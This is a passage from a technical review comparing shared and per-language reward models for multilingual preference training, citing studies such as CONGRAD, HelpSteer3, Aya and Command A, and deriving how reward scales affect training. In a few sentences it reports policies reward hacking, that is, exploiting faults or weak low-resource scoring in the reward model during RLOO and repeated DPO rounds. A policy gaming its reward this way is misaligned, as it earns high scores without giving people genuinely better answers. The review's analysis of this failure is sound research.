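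But a reward model's input includes the prompt, so its score can depend on the language. Suppose the formal answer's score leads by a + b in the first language and by a − b in the second. If a is 0.49 and b is 0.90, the model predicts that the formal answer is preferred 80 percent of the time in the first language and 40 percent in the second. Pairwise accuracy is then 80 percent in the first language and 60 percent in the second, whereas the blind model, which scores formality the same way in both languages, would get 80 and 40 percent.

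In the same example, adding capacity removes the conflict. With a alone, training settles at 0.41, where the gradients in the two languages are −0.2 and +0.2, a complete conflict. Adding b, a parameter that depends on the language and starts at zero, makes the gradients (−0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, −0.2). These are at right angles, and raising b lowers both losses.

Differing preferences alone therefore do not require separate models, but they do require labels in each language, since a reward model trained only on English would learn only the English rate. The model also needs enough labels to learn where a language differs. With only 169 Indonesian samples, a shared model may apply the majority's preferences to Indonesian, though a separate model would have no more Indonesian data to learn from.

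Training a separate reward model for each language doesn't help with disagreements within a language. If Spanish speakers in Mexico and Spain prefer different levels of formality, a Spanish-only reward model will average their preferences just as a shared one would, unless the prompt indicates the country.

### Where the diagnosis came from

Earlier studies of multilingual models had noticed that adding languages could hurt high-resource ones. Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, made the first systematic study of the causes. They pretrained small language models on Wikipedia, some on a single language and others on that language plus English. They then fine-tuned each model on tasks in the language, such as finding the names of people and places in text. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, on that task:

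| Language | Sentences for pretraining (millions) | One language | With English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 16.2 | 88.0 | 86.5 |
| Russian | 13.1 | 87.8 | 84.2 |
| Arabic | 8.7 | 89.2 | 86.9 |
| Hindi | 0.5 | 89.1 | 88.3 |
| Telugu | 0.3 | 82.1 | 76.2 |
| Swahili | 0.2 | 85.1 | 86.1 |
| French, reduced | 0.1 | 81.7 | 83.2 |
| Russian, reduced | 0.1 | 82.4 | 82.7 |

Adding English hurt every language except Swahili, and the biggest loss was in Telugu, a low-resource language. It helped only languages with 0.2 million sentences or fewer. With so little text, the single-language models overfitted, improving on their training text while getting worse on new text. So a low-resource language won't necessarily gain from joint training, and one with slightly more data may do worse.

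To look for a mechanism, Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov measured gradient cosine similarity during pretraining. In the first few epochs of 10,000 steps each, it was negative between English and Arabic and between English and French, but positive between two batches of English. Arabic gradients were less similar to English ones than French gradients were. They also tested which parameters were unnecessary for each language, and found some that mattered to only one language in the pair.

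They then gave each language its own copy of some layers. With separate feedforward layers, which process each word's representation independently, the average score for finding names rose from 84.7 to 86.5, close to the single-language models' 86.9. But when they fine-tuned the model in English and tested it in the other languages, the average fell from 57.4 to 13.8. Separating parameters had removed most of the transfer between languages along with most of the interference. Small language-specific adapters, trained to help every language, avoided that loss.

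Grouping related languages did not remove the interference. Adding Marathi to the English-Hindi model and Kannada to the English-Telugu model left scores in Hindi and Telugu almost unchanged. This is a further reason to doubt that reward models for language families would avoid interference, although related languages did improve transfer from English. Measuring which languages harm each other may work better. *Interference Matrix* (2025) did this for pairs of languages, then trained models on larger groups. Models did worse when trained with languages that had interfered strongly in the pairs than with languages that had interfered little.

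These results come from pretraining. Separate reward models built on the same multilingual base all inherit any interference from pretraining, so training them separately avoids only the interference that arises while learning from preference pairs.

There is less evidence on the reward training stage. *Themis* (2026), a project on reward models for computer code, says earlier findings range from strong interference to positive transfer, and cites Okapi and M-RewardBench as examples of interference. But neither of those two compared joint training with separate training. In *Themis*'s own experiments, training on all programming languages together gave the best results, although programming languages may have more in common than human languages as different as English and Basque.

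### Filtering out conflicting preference pairs

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *CONGRAD*, tried to reduce interference by choosing which preference pairs to train on. They trained policies with DPO and had no separate reward model. The policies were Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and the languages were English, Italian, Chinese, Portuguese, Korean, Spanish, German, Arabic, Japanese and French. Each policy went through five rounds of training:

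1. The policy writes four answers to each prompt and scores them itself, using English scoring instructions for every language. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a preference pair.
2. From the second round on, the method computes the gradient of each new pair and keeps the half of the pairs in each language whose gradients are most similar to a shared direction.
3. The policy trains on the remaining pairs with DPO and a penalty on length. The method keeps a running average of the gradients in each language, removes conflicts between these averages with PCGrad and adds them up. The sum is the shared direction for the next round.

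Storing a full gradient for each language would take too much memory, so the method compresses the gradients with random projections.

GPT-4o compared each policy's answers with those of its starting model. The table gives win rates for Llama after the fifth round:

| Language | Separate policies | Joint, all pairs | Joint, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 52.5 | 61.8 | 72.0 |
| Portuguese | 59.2 | 66.0 | 70.6 |
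| Spanish | 60.6 | 67.8 | 71.5 |
| French | 73.8 | 74.5 | 80.0 |
| English | 55.8 | 54.6 | 57.9 |
| German | 64.0 | 63.0 | 71.5 |
| Korean | 76.0 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| Japanese | 76.5 | 74.0 | 84.0 |
| Chinese | 71.2 | 64.6 | 75.4 |
| Arabic | 71.3 | 64.0 | 64.9 |
| Average | 66.1 | 66.5 | 72.6 |

Without filtering, joint training made no difference on average, but it helped the four Romance languages and hurt the other six. Gemma did not show the same pattern, so these results don't establish that related languages help each other. Gemma's largest gains from joint training were in Arabic and Korean, at about 25 points each, and its accuracy in French fell slightly.

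The joint policy's losses in Chinese and Arabic may come from having fewer prompts in those languages rather than from interference. Li and colleagues kept the total number of prompts equal, so each separate policy trained on 1,000 prompts in its own language and the joint policy trained on 100 in each language. The gains in Italian and Spanish are good evidence of positive transfer, because the joint policy achieved them with a tenth as many prompts in each language.

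Filtering raised the average by 6.1 points for Llama. For Gemma, it raised the best average over the five rounds by 9.0 points, from 59.5 to 68.6. Li and colleagues conclude that interference was present and that the filter reduced it. However, a much simpler filter, which ignores conflicts between languages and keeps the pairs with the largest gap between the policy's own scores, reached 70.6 for Llama and 67.7 for Gemma. That is about two thirds of the improvement for Llama and nine tenths for Gemma. Much of the benefit may therefore come from removing badly scored pairs. The Arabic results also suggest this, since Arabic had the largest loss under joint training and filtering recovered less than a point of it.

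The two filters chose largely different pairs. Their selections shared 214 pairs, close to the 197 expected by chance, so combining the filters might work better than using either one. A useful test would be to filter each language's pairs by their similarity to that language's own average gradient. If this worked as well as the multilingual version, conflict between languages could not be the main explanation.

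The filter also improved results in Hindi, Vietnamese and Russian, which were not in the training data. It could in principle also select pairs for a reward model, because it requires only a gradient for each pair, which the Bradley-Terry loss provides. But the experiments did not include reward models or severely low-resource languages, and all the preferences came from the policies themselves.

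### Resolving conflicts inside the model

In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) keep all the data and change the training step. They test this on supervised fine-tuning, which is further from reward modelling, and name preference training as an open problem.

One study first measured gradient conflicts between eight languages (English, Chinese, Italian, Arabic, Korean, Indonesian, Bengali and Swahili). In Llama-3-8B, the cosine similarities between gradients varied widely and were often negative, which indicates conflict. In Qwen3-8B, which is better in these languages, they were mostly positive, with occasional sharp conflicts. Conflicts tended to concentrate in certain layers, often the early or late ones.

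Methods such as PCGrad normally need the full gradient for every language at once. When training runs on several processors, the software already divides the gradient into blocks, called buckets, and handles them one at a time. Hoang and colleagues resolve conflicts within each bucket as it arrives, then discard the separate gradients. They tried three rules:

- PCGrad removes the conflicting part of each gradient, as in the example above.
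- MGDA takes the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the gradients. Unless that vector is zero, a small enough step against it lowers the loss in every language.
- CAGrad looks for the step that does most for the language that gains least, while staying close to the average gradient.

The training data were 1,630 English examples of conversation and reasoning, which Gemini 2.0 Flash translated into the other seven languages. The tests covered reading comprehension, science, mathematics and general knowledge. The baselines were ordinary fine-tuning and a version that balanced the languages in each step. Average scores in the eight languages were:

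| Base model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary | Balanced | Three conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 44.0 | 45.3 | 46.2 to 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 44.7 | 46.1 | 46.9 to 47.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.4 | 62.0 | 62.2 | 63.6 to 64.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 67.6 | 68.1 | 69.2 to 69.5 |

All three rules beat both baselines with every base model, scoring 0.8 to 1.8 points above the balanced version. They also did better in five languages outside the training data, by 0.9 to 2.7 points. In a separate test on translation between English and four other languages (Vietnamese, Indonesian, Thai and Tamil), the best rule beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.1 to 4.3 points into English and by 0.9 to 1.6 points from English.

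The gains are consistent, but conflict between languages may not explain all of them. Qwen3-8B had far fewer conflicts than Llama-3-8B, yet it gained about as much over the balanced baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning had also made both Qwen models worse, so some of the benefit may come from losing less of what the base model had already learned.

Treating the whole model as one bucket gave nearly the same accuracy as dividing it up, so the study also doesn't support the idea that conflicts need fixing layer by layer. The benefit of small buckets is lower memory use. Training Qwen3-8B needed 61 GB at its peak with buckets and 86 GB without them, compared with 60.5 GB for ordinary fine-tuning. A developer could therefore try the method on a shared reward model without buying processors with more memory.

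Hoang and colleagues compared ways of training one joint model but did not include separate models for each language. Their results show that joint training can be improved, but not whether it was worse than separate training. Other work on policies suggests that training in one language usually helps in others. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained policies with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks in eleven languages, one language at a time. Training in Swahili transferred much less well to other languages, but it still improved on the base model.

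### Combining the HelpSteer3-Preference data

The closest thing to a direct demonstration of interference in reward models comes from Wang and colleagues at Nvidia. Besides the English and multilingual reward models, they trained one on all of HelpSteer3-Preference. They also trained generative versions of all three. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks:

| Training data | RM-Bench, scalar | JudgeBench, scalar | RM-Bench, generative | JudgeBench, generative |
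|---|---|---|---|---|
| English parts | 79.9 | 73.7 | 82.8 | 73.4 |
| Multilingual part | 82.4 | 69.4 | 84.2 | 72.3 |
| Everything | 78.5 | 68.9 | 82.7 | 75.1 |

The combined scalar model did worse than the other two on both benchmarks, even though it had the most data. This seems to be largely because of how the models treat length. The better answer is longer or more heavily formatted in RM-Bench's easy pairs, while the worse answer has those features in the hard pairs. The English model scored 92.1 percent on the easy pairs and 71.1 percent on the hard ones, while the multilingual model scored 86.5 and 80.0 percent.

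Long wrong answers lowered the English model's accuracy more than the multilingual model's. When both answers were short, the English and multilingual models preferred the correct one almost equally often, 84.6 and 84.7 percent of the time. When the wrong answer was long, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8 percent and the multilingual model's to 78.3 percent. Preferred answers in the English parts of the training data were also 9 to 19 percent longer than rejected ones, compared with less than 4 percent longer in the multilingual part.

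Wang and colleagues suggest that mixing these tendencies lowered the combined model's accuracy. Yet on the hard pairs the combined model scored 71.9 percent, almost the same as the English model. A model that had learned to favour long answers in English, and to give length less weight in other languages, would be expected to score this way because both benchmarks are in English. But the English parts also make up 80 percent of the data, so a model that treated every language the same could score about the same. Tests in Korean or French could show which explanation is right.

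For this reason, the 3.9-point gap between the combined and multilingual models on RM-Bench says little about interference. The gap to the English model is more relevant, at 1.4 points on RM-Bench and 4.8 on JudgeBench. Even that gap may have nothing to do with language, because the parts of the dataset differ in other ways:

- Scale AI's annotators labelled the English parts, and a different company, Translated, supplied those for the multilingual part, which may be why ratings there clustered around a tie.
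- The general and science prompts came from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that runs to April 2024. The multilingual prompts came from ShareGPT, which ends a year earlier and may contain easier questions. (The coding prompts, which count as English, also came from ShareGPT.)
- The multilingual part excludes tasks that need coding ability, and both benchmarks include coding problems.

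If two English datasets differed this much, combining them might lower accuracy too. Isolating the effect of language would require the same company to collect labels for the same kinds of prompts in every language.

Combining the data did less harm to the generative models. The combined version had the best score on JudgeBench, 1.7 points above the English one, and was within 0.1 points of it on RM-Bench. Wang and colleagues think that generative models adapt better to differences between the parts of the data, which is plausible because they can apply different criteria to different prompts in their written assessments. But the generative models also started from a different base model, a 49-billion-parameter reasoning model instead of Llama-3.3-70B, and were trained with reinforcement learning instead of the Bradley-Terry loss, so any of these differences could explain the result.

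Wang and colleagues also used the scalar English and multilingual models to train policies from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, along with an older Nvidia reward model for comparison. They did not train a policy with the combined model, so there is no evidence on whether its lower accuracy would have mattered. All three tests of the policies are in English:

| Reward model used | MT-Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench | Characters per answer, Arena Hard |
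|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 | 3,020 |
| English | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 10,203 |
| Multilingual | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 | 2,946 |
| Older Nvidia model | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 | 3,558 |

Training with the English reward model produced the highest scores and answers more than three times as long as before. When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, which represents music as text, the policy trained with this model added a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips on composing. The policy trained with the multilingual model gave the tune and a short explanation. The longer answer might suit a beginner, but its length also suggests over-optimisation, because the policy had taken a mild preference for longer answers far beyond anything in the reward model's training data.

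Answer length can't be the whole reason for the multilingual model's weaker results. The older reward model raised the Arena Hard score by 18.3 points with answers only 18 percent longer, although its accuracy on RM-Bench was 70.7 percent, compared with 82.4 for the multilingual model. The choice of prompts may have mattered more. Each policy was trained on the same prompts as its reward model, so the policy using the multilingual reward model was trained in 13 other languages and then tested in English. It was also trained for only 90 steps, compared with 430 for the policy using the English reward model. A fair comparison would use the same prompts and number of steps for each reward model and test the policies in all the languages they are meant for.

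## The Aya experiments: one reward model for 23 languages

In Cohere's Aya experiments, a single reward model supplied all the judgements for preference training in 23 languages. Dang and colleagues began with Aya 23 8B, which Cohere had fine-tuned on instructions in those languages but not on preferences. They varied the languages in the policy's training data, the amount of data and the training method, but not the reward model.

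### From 50,000 prompts to labelled pairs

The team took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT and translated them into the other 22 languages with NLLB. Two Cohere models then answered each prompt. Command R+, which Cohere had trained for multilingual use, answered in the language of the prompt. Command, which is mainly an English model, answered in English, and the team translated its answers. Cohere's reward model scored both answers, and the higher-scoring one became the preferred answer in the pair.

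Dang and colleagues blamed translated data for Okapi's poor results, so they wanted translated text to serve mostly as the answer the policy was trained to avoid. The reward model ranked the translated answer lower 91 percent of the time.

The labels therefore partly reflect which answer was translated. A rule that always chose Command R+ would reproduce 91 percent of them. Command R+ is also the better multilingual model, so some of Command's losses may have nothing to do with translation. Neither answer in the English pairs is a translation, so those pairs could help separate the two causes, but Dang and colleagues don't report how often Command lost in English.

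This also limits how much the choice of reward model could have changed the pairs. If 23 separate reward models had also ranked the translated answer lower 91 percent of the time, they could have disagreed with the shared model on at most 18 percent of the pairs.

The team checked the reward model by comparing its rankings with GPT-4 Turbo's on 512 examples per language. The examples were Command and Command R+ answers to prompts from Dolly, a public instruction dataset. The rankings matched 87.3 percent of the time on average, with 87.9 percent in English, 91.0 in Portuguese, 88.7 in Vietnamese, 85.5 in German and 84.4 in Turkish. With 512 examples the margin of error is about three points, so Turkish is clearly below Portuguese, but its gap from the average could be due to chance.

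High agreement is also easy to reach when one answer usually wins. Two judges that each picked Command R+ at random 91 percent of the time would agree on 84 percent of pairs. It isn't clear how closely the Dolly pairs matched the training pairs in how often one answer won, so the 87.3 percent agreement may be much less impressive than it looks.

### How RLOO uses the reward model

Dang and colleagues trained some policies with DPO on the fixed pairs and others with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a reinforcement-learning method in which the reward model scores new answers during training. For each prompt, the policy writes k answers. Each answer gets a reward Rᵢ, which is its score minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model. RLOO then compares that reward with the average for the other answers:

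Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

The result is called the advantage. Training makes the policy more likely to give an answer with a positive advantage and less likely to give one with a negative advantage, in proportion to the size of the advantage. PPO trains an additional network to predict the expected reward, whereas RLOO calculates this baseline from the other answers' rewards and so needs less memory. Cohere used k = 2, so if the two answers' rewards are 2.0 and 0.5, their advantages are 1.5 and −1.5.

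RLOO doesn't use Command's translated answers, because the policy writes both answers. The reward model has to distinguish between two Greek answers by the same model, which is probably harder than distinguishing a Command R+ answer from a translated Command answer. Its agreement with GPT-4 Turbo on the Command pairs is therefore weak evidence that it can distinguish between two answers by the policy.

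### Results with one, five and 23 languages

There were four training mixtures. Three had 50,000 prompts in total, divided among one, five or 23 languages, and the fourth had 10,000 prompts in each of the 23. The five languages were English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy with the original Aya 23 8B on 200 Dolly prompts per language. It could declare a tie, so a policy can win less than half the time and still be better than the original. The net figures below are wins minus losses, in percentage points:

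| Method and languages | Total prompts | English: win / loss | English: net | 23-language average: win / loss | Average: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, English only | 50,000 | 52.0 / 33.5 | 18.5 | 43.3 / 40.6 | 2.7 |
| DPO, 5 languages | 50,000 | 50.5 / 28.5 | 22.0 | 43.8 / 39.1 | 4.7 |
| DPO, 23 languages | 50,000 | 44.5 / 36.5 | 8.0 | 47.0 / 37.1 | 9.9 |
| DPO, 23 languages | 230,000 | 57.5 / 31.0 | 26.5 | 50.2 / 39.0 | 11.2 |
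| RLOO, English only | 50,000 | 47.5 / 38.5 | 9.0 | 46.4 / 38.9 | 7.5 |
| RLOO, 5 languages | 50,000 | 55.5 / 30.5 | 25.0 | 54.4 / 35.8 | 18.6 |
| RLOO, 23 languages | 50,000 | 53.0 / 37.0 | 16.0 | 54.0 / 38.0 | 16.0 |
| RLOO, 23 languages | 230,000 | 53.0 / 35.0 | 18.0 | 53.4 / 37.0 | 16.4 |

The margin of error on a net figure is about 13 points for one language and three points for the 23-language average, if the comparisons are independent. So the gain from English-only DPO is barely distinguishable from zero, and the three multilingual RLOO runs are about equally good. Dang and colleagues' main result, a 54.4 percent win rate, comes from the five-language run.

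Summarisation benefited more from the full set of languages. In 15 languages, the RLOO policy's net advantage over Aya 23 rose from 22.2 points with English-only training to 34.9 with five languages and 45.4 with 23, all with 50,000 prompts. DPO's best net advantage was 19.2 points, with 230,000 prompts. The best DPO policy wrote summaries 70 percent longer than the original model's, while the best RLOO policy's were 24 percent longer, so a judge that favours length would have inflated DPO's result more.

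### Transfer to languages with no preference data

RLOO training on five languages also worked in the other 18, where the policy won 54.9 percent of comparisons and lost 35.5. The policy trained with RLOO on English alone won 46.3 percent and lost 39.3 in the 22 languages without preference data. DPO transferred much less, with the English-only policy winning 42.9 percent and losing 40.9, and the five-language policy winning 43.3 and losing 39.5.

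The averages imply a net gain of about 16 points in the five languages in the RLOO training data, slightly less than the 19 points in the 18 languages left out. The reward model never scored an answer in Greek or Hindi during that run. A developer may therefore be able to improve a policy in many languages using good reward models, shared or separate, for only a few of them.

However, Aya 23 had already been pretrained and fine-tuned in all 23 languages. The experiment shows that preferences can transfer to languages the policy has already been trained on, but not whether they would transfer to others, such as Wolof or Lao.

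### Why English fell under DPO

When the DPO mixture went from English only to 23 languages at a fixed budget, the English win rate fell from 52.0 to 44.5 percent. With RLOO, it rose from 47.5 to 53.0 percent. Dang and colleagues conclude that DPO is more prone to negative interference than RLOO.

But the number of English prompts also fell, from 50,000 to about 2,200. The five-language mixture and the largest mixture each had 10,000 English prompts, so comparing them shows the effect of adding languages while keeping the amount of English fixed. DPO's net English result was 22.0 with five languages and 26.5 with 23, so a shortage of English pairs seems to explain the fall in English performance better than interference does. The fall might also be due to chance, since with 200 prompts the margin of error on a difference between two win rates is about ten points.

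### The decline of the largest RLOO run

The RLOO run with 230,000 prompts got much worse after half an epoch (half a pass through its data). The results above don't show this decline because they use the best checkpoint from each run. Dang and colleagues suggest that over-optimisation caused it. They think the reward model may be easier to exploit in low-resource languages, and that this run gave the policy more languages and prompts in which to exploit it.

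Another possibility is that the large run declined because it went on longer. It began to decline about half an epoch into its 230,000 prompts, or after about 115,000 prompts. The smaller runs stopped at about the same point, after two epochs of 50,000 prompts (100,000 in total), and all of them did best at their final checkpoint. One of these smaller runs covered the same 23 languages, so the number of languages can't be the whole explanation.

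Results by language over the course of training would help here. If the reward kept rising in every language but quality fell only in Hebrew, the reward model would probably be scoring Hebrew badly. The published results by language cover only the best checkpoint, where RLOO had a net gain in all 23 languages, from 7.0 points in French to 36.0 in Hindi. The standard deviation of these gains was 7.4 points. Sampling 200 prompts per language would be expected to produce about 6.6 points on its own, so most of the variation could be noise. The DPO policy trained on the same prompts improved in 22 languages and got 10.5 points worse in Spanish.

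### What the comparison leaves out

These results show that one reward model can serve 23 languages, but not that it is better than 23 separate ones, because no policy was trained with separate reward models. The English-only runs used the same Cohere reward model as the other runs, and Dang and colleagues don't say which languages its training data covered, so those runs don't test an English-trained reward model either.

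The experiments did not compare the shared reward model with separate ones for each language. That would require training 23 reward models from the same base model and preference data, then repeating the RLOO run with them. Many of the team's runs took about five days on eight processors, so a company that trains such models could afford the additional policy run. The comparison would also need human judges in at least some languages, because GPT-4 Turbo was the only judge of the policies and usually agreed with the reward model. A policy that exploited a bias common to both would have looked better than it was.

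### Judges that write the language badly

A shared reward model will often be worse at a low-resource language than a policy pretrained specifically for that language. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) tested whether training with such a reward model makes the policy less fluent. They studied Norwegian Bokmål, which has several pretrained models but no instruction datasets written by native speakers.

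They took NorMistral 11B, a model with extra pretraining in Norwegian, and fine-tuned it briefly on 1,000 English conversations. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on translated prompts, sampling eight answers to each. Mistral Nemo 12B, a general model that writes poor Norwegian, graded the answers for overall quality and was given a good English answer to each prompt. For comparison, they also fine-tuned NorMistral directly on translated answers.

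Five native speakers compared the fluency of the answers. The policy trained with the judge won 67.5 percent of comparisons against the policy trained on translations and 91.8 percent against the judge itself, counting ties as half a win.

The team repeated the training with seven other judges and measured fluency with an automatic scorer. The scorer had agreed with native speakers on 85.5 percent of the pairs where the speakers had a clear preference. The judges' fluency ranged from 39.0 to 84.2 percent, yet every policy scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The correlation between judge fluency and policy fluency was only 0.067. Samuel and colleagues think the policies stayed fluent because they trained on their own already fluent answers. When the team translated the 1,000 initial conversations into Norwegian, the final fluency fell from 94.2 to 91.0.

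RLOO may have done better than DPO in the Aya experiments partly because it trained the policy only on the policy's own answers, whereas about 9 percent of the preferred answers in the translated DPO pairs were translations.

The Norwegian judges all understood the language well, scoring between 86 and 92 percent on a reading-comprehension test. The study therefore provides little evidence about reward models that barely understand a language, such as those that scored close to guessing in Bodo and Santali. It also measured only how the choice of judge affects fluency, though Samuel and colleagues expect it to affect other qualities of the answers. A developer choosing a reward model for a low-resource language should probably test whether it understands answers in that language before considering how well it writes.

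### Cohere's later models

Cohere kept using shared reward models and specialised its policies instead. *Aya Expanse* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes models with 8 and 32 billion parameters for the same 23 languages. The team trained a pool of models for different groups of languages, had them all answer each prompt, and used an internal reward model to choose the best answer for fine-tuning. The team then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers for a first stage of DPO, and ran three more rounds in which the reward model ranked new answers from the latest policy.

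For the 8-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on the chosen answers raised the win rate against Google's Gemma 2 9B by 9.1 points compared with Aya 23, and preference training added another 7.1. More than three rounds brought little further gain and sometimes led to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits faults in the reward model. Using one reward model for every stage is convenient, but if it scores Greek answers wrongly, the error affects the fine-tuning data and every set of preference pairs.

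*Command A* (2025), the report on a larger Cohere model, gives more detail about the reward model. Cohere trained it with the Bradley-Terry loss in two stages, first on about 4 million lower-quality samples and then on about 350,000 better ones. It used two stages because reward models tended to memorise their data, and their performance collapsed on a second pass through the same samples. The trained model scored 92.7 percent on RewardBench, an English benchmark. In describing reward modelling, the report doesn't mention any division by language or give accuracy for individual languages.

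Cohere trained separate expert policies for different skills: code, safety, retrieval, mathematics, long documents and multilingual tasks. The multilingual expert covered all 23 languages. To improve the training data, the team collected answers from all the experts and kept those the reward models scored highest. In many multilingual datasets, human evaluators found these answers as good as or better than the human-written ones.

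Cohere's *Tiny Aya* (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, 2026) presents a 3.35-billion-parameter model for 70 languages, with one global version and three regional versions for South Asia, for Africa and West Asia, and for Europe and Asia-Pacific. Each regional version merges the parameters of a policy fine-tuned for that region with those of the global policy. For some of the fine-tuning data, Command A compared answers from three teacher models and combined their best parts, so all the regions still shared a single judge.

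Preference training had only a small role. The team applied it to the global version, mainly to teach the model its name and supported languages while keeping it safe. They kept the training short so the model would not forget what it had learned. Tiny Aya is therefore evidence that Cohere found regional policies useful, but it doesn't show that regional reward models would be useful too.

The Tiny Aya team (Salamanca and colleagues) also stopped using win rates during development, and instead had a judge rate accuracy, instruction following, coherence and fluency separately. An early version had won over 90 percent of comparisons with Gemma 3 4B in Welsh simply because it could write in Welsh. The 2024 study has similar cases. Its largest RLOO run beat Mistral 7B in 97.0 percent of comparisons in Greek but only 36.5 percent in English, and the Greek figure is probably due more to Mistral's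 weak Greek than to preference training.

### When score scales differ between languages

If a developer replaces one shared reward model with several separate ones, the policy may also receive scores on different scales. Suppose the reward model for language k gives scores of aₖr(x, y) + bₖ(x), where r is the score on a common scale, aₖ is a positive number and bₖ(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt. The best policy under the penalised objective is then

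π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(aₖr(x, y)/β)

The offset bₖ(x) cancels because it multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by the same amount. The scale aₖ remains, and has the same effect on the best policy as changing the drift penalty from β to β/aₖ. For example, if two Korean answers start out equally likely, their scores are one point apart, and β is 0.5, the best policy gives the better answer 88 percent of the time. If the Korean reward model doubles every score, this rises to 98 percent, as it would if β were halved to 0.25.

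When one policy trains on all the languages, the scale has a second effect. Let Gₖ be the gradient of the average reward in language k on the common scale, and Hₖ the gradient of the drift from the starting model. The combined update follows

Σₖ (aₖGₖ − βHₖ) = Σₖ aₖ(Gₖ − (β/aₖ)Hₖ)

Doubling the Korean scores therefore also doubles Korean's weight in training. The Aya RLOO runs used a β of only 0.01, so a difference in scale between languages would probably have affected training more through this weighting than through the KL penalty.

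Score scales can differ between languages because some languages have more consistent labels than others. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the gap between two scores should match the log-odds of the preference. The gap should be about 2.2 if 90 percent of labellers prefer one answer, but about 0.85 if only 70 percent do. A reward model trained on less consistent Indonesian labels would give scores closer together than one trained on consistent German labels. A shared model can learn the same difference. Soft labels, which give the probability of each preference, can also affect the spread. *Command A* used a value of 0.999 for its most reliable pairs, which corresponds to a gap of 6.9. If most of those pairs were in English, English scores could be more spread out than scores in other languages.

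Whether any of this affects the policy depends on how training uses the scores. Best-of-n selection and DPO pairs built from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers depend only on the order of scores within each prompt, so an offset or a positive scale doesn't change them. In RLOO, subtracting the other answers' average score removes the offset but leaves the scale. PPO's learned baseline can also absorb an offset, but not the scale.

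Command A used a method called contrastive policy gradient. For two answers, its loss is

[(R₁ − β log(π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x))) − (R₂ − β log(π(y₂|x)/π₀(y₂|x)))]²

Here R₁ and R₂ are the scores before any drift penalty. An offset added to both scores cancels in the subtraction. But if both scores double, the policy has to shift the relative log-probabilities of the two answers twice as far to bring the loss to zero.

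Samuel and colleagues' method removes both. It subtracts the average score for a prompt and divides by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt:

[(aₖrᵢ + bₖ) − (aₖ·mean(r) + bₖ)] / (aₖ·sd(r)) = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

They add the drift penalty as a separate term, so its relative strength no longer depends on the language's reward scale. If the penalty were included in the reward before normalisation, the scale would not cancel completely. Dividing by a single standard deviation computed across a mixed-language batch would leave the differences in scale between languages in place.

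| Use of the scores | Offset within a prompt | Language-specific scale |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, or DPO on highest and lowest scores | Cancels | Cancels |
| RLOO | Cancels | Remains |
| PPO with a learned baseline | Mostly cancels | Remains |
| Contrastive policy gradient | Cancels | Remains |
| Normalising within each prompt, separate penalty | Cancels | Cancels |
| Dropping prompts with low average scores | Remains | Remains |

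Filtering is the exception because it compares scores across prompts. In the last stage of Command A's training, Cohere removed prompts from the preference data if their answers had a low average score. A filter with one cut-off for all languages could remove too many or too few Turkish prompts if the Turkish scores had an offset, so a separate cut-off for each language would be safer.

Normalising within each prompt can amplify noise. If a reward model can't distinguish between eight Lao answers, their scores may differ only by noise, but dividing by the standard deviation makes those differences as influential as large, reliable ones in English. A gentler correction is to divide all the scores in a language by one number, the typical spread among the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. This puts the languages on a similar scale while keeping near-ties small. However, it also removes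 the stronger effective penalty that applies when scores are close together, which may be useful where inconsistent labels are the cause.

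## Shared models with language-specific parts or adaptation

A developer doesn't have to choose between 23 separate reward models and one shared model. Some designs share most of the parameters and add a small part for each language. Others adapt a shared model to a new language, or train separate models and combine them afterwards. The table compares them for 23 languages, using Llama-3.1-8B as the base model and two bytes per parameter:

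| Design | What the languages share | Storage | Choice of part at use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring head per language | Everything except the last layer | 16 GB + 0.2 MB | Language label |
| Adapter per language, rank 16 | The base weights | 16 GB + 1.9 GB | Language label or learned router |
| Shared model fine-tuned on each language | The starting parameters | 368 GB, or 18 GB with adapters | Language label |
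| Merged monolingual models | Everything, after merging | 16 GB | None needed |

### A scoring head for each language

A reward model's last layer multiplies each number in the model's final internal state by a weight and adds up the results. In Llama-3.1-8B that state, h(x, y), has 4,096 numbers. With a separate last layer (a head) for each language k, the score is

rₖ(x, y) = wₖ · h(x, y)

Each language has its own head, and the rest of the model is shared. The 23 heads have 94,208 weights in total. The software uses the dataset's language label to choose the head during training and a language detector to choose it afterwards.

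Language-specific heads work well when speakers of different languages prefer different qualities in an answer. If some direction in h tracks formality, the Korean head can give it more weight than the Spanish head does. But a head can't add knowledge of a language that the shared model lacks. If the model produces almost the same h for a good Lao answer and a bad one, no choice of weights will separate them reliably.

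A head can also overfit, since 4,096 weights can easily fit the 169 Indonesian samples in HelpSteer3-Preference by chance. One remedy is to train a shared head w first and then penalise each language's head for moving away from it, by minimising

Lₖ(wₖ) + λ|wₖ − w|²

The heads are independent when λ is zero and all the same when λ is very large. A developer could use a larger λ for Indonesian than for Chinese.

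### A small adapter for each language

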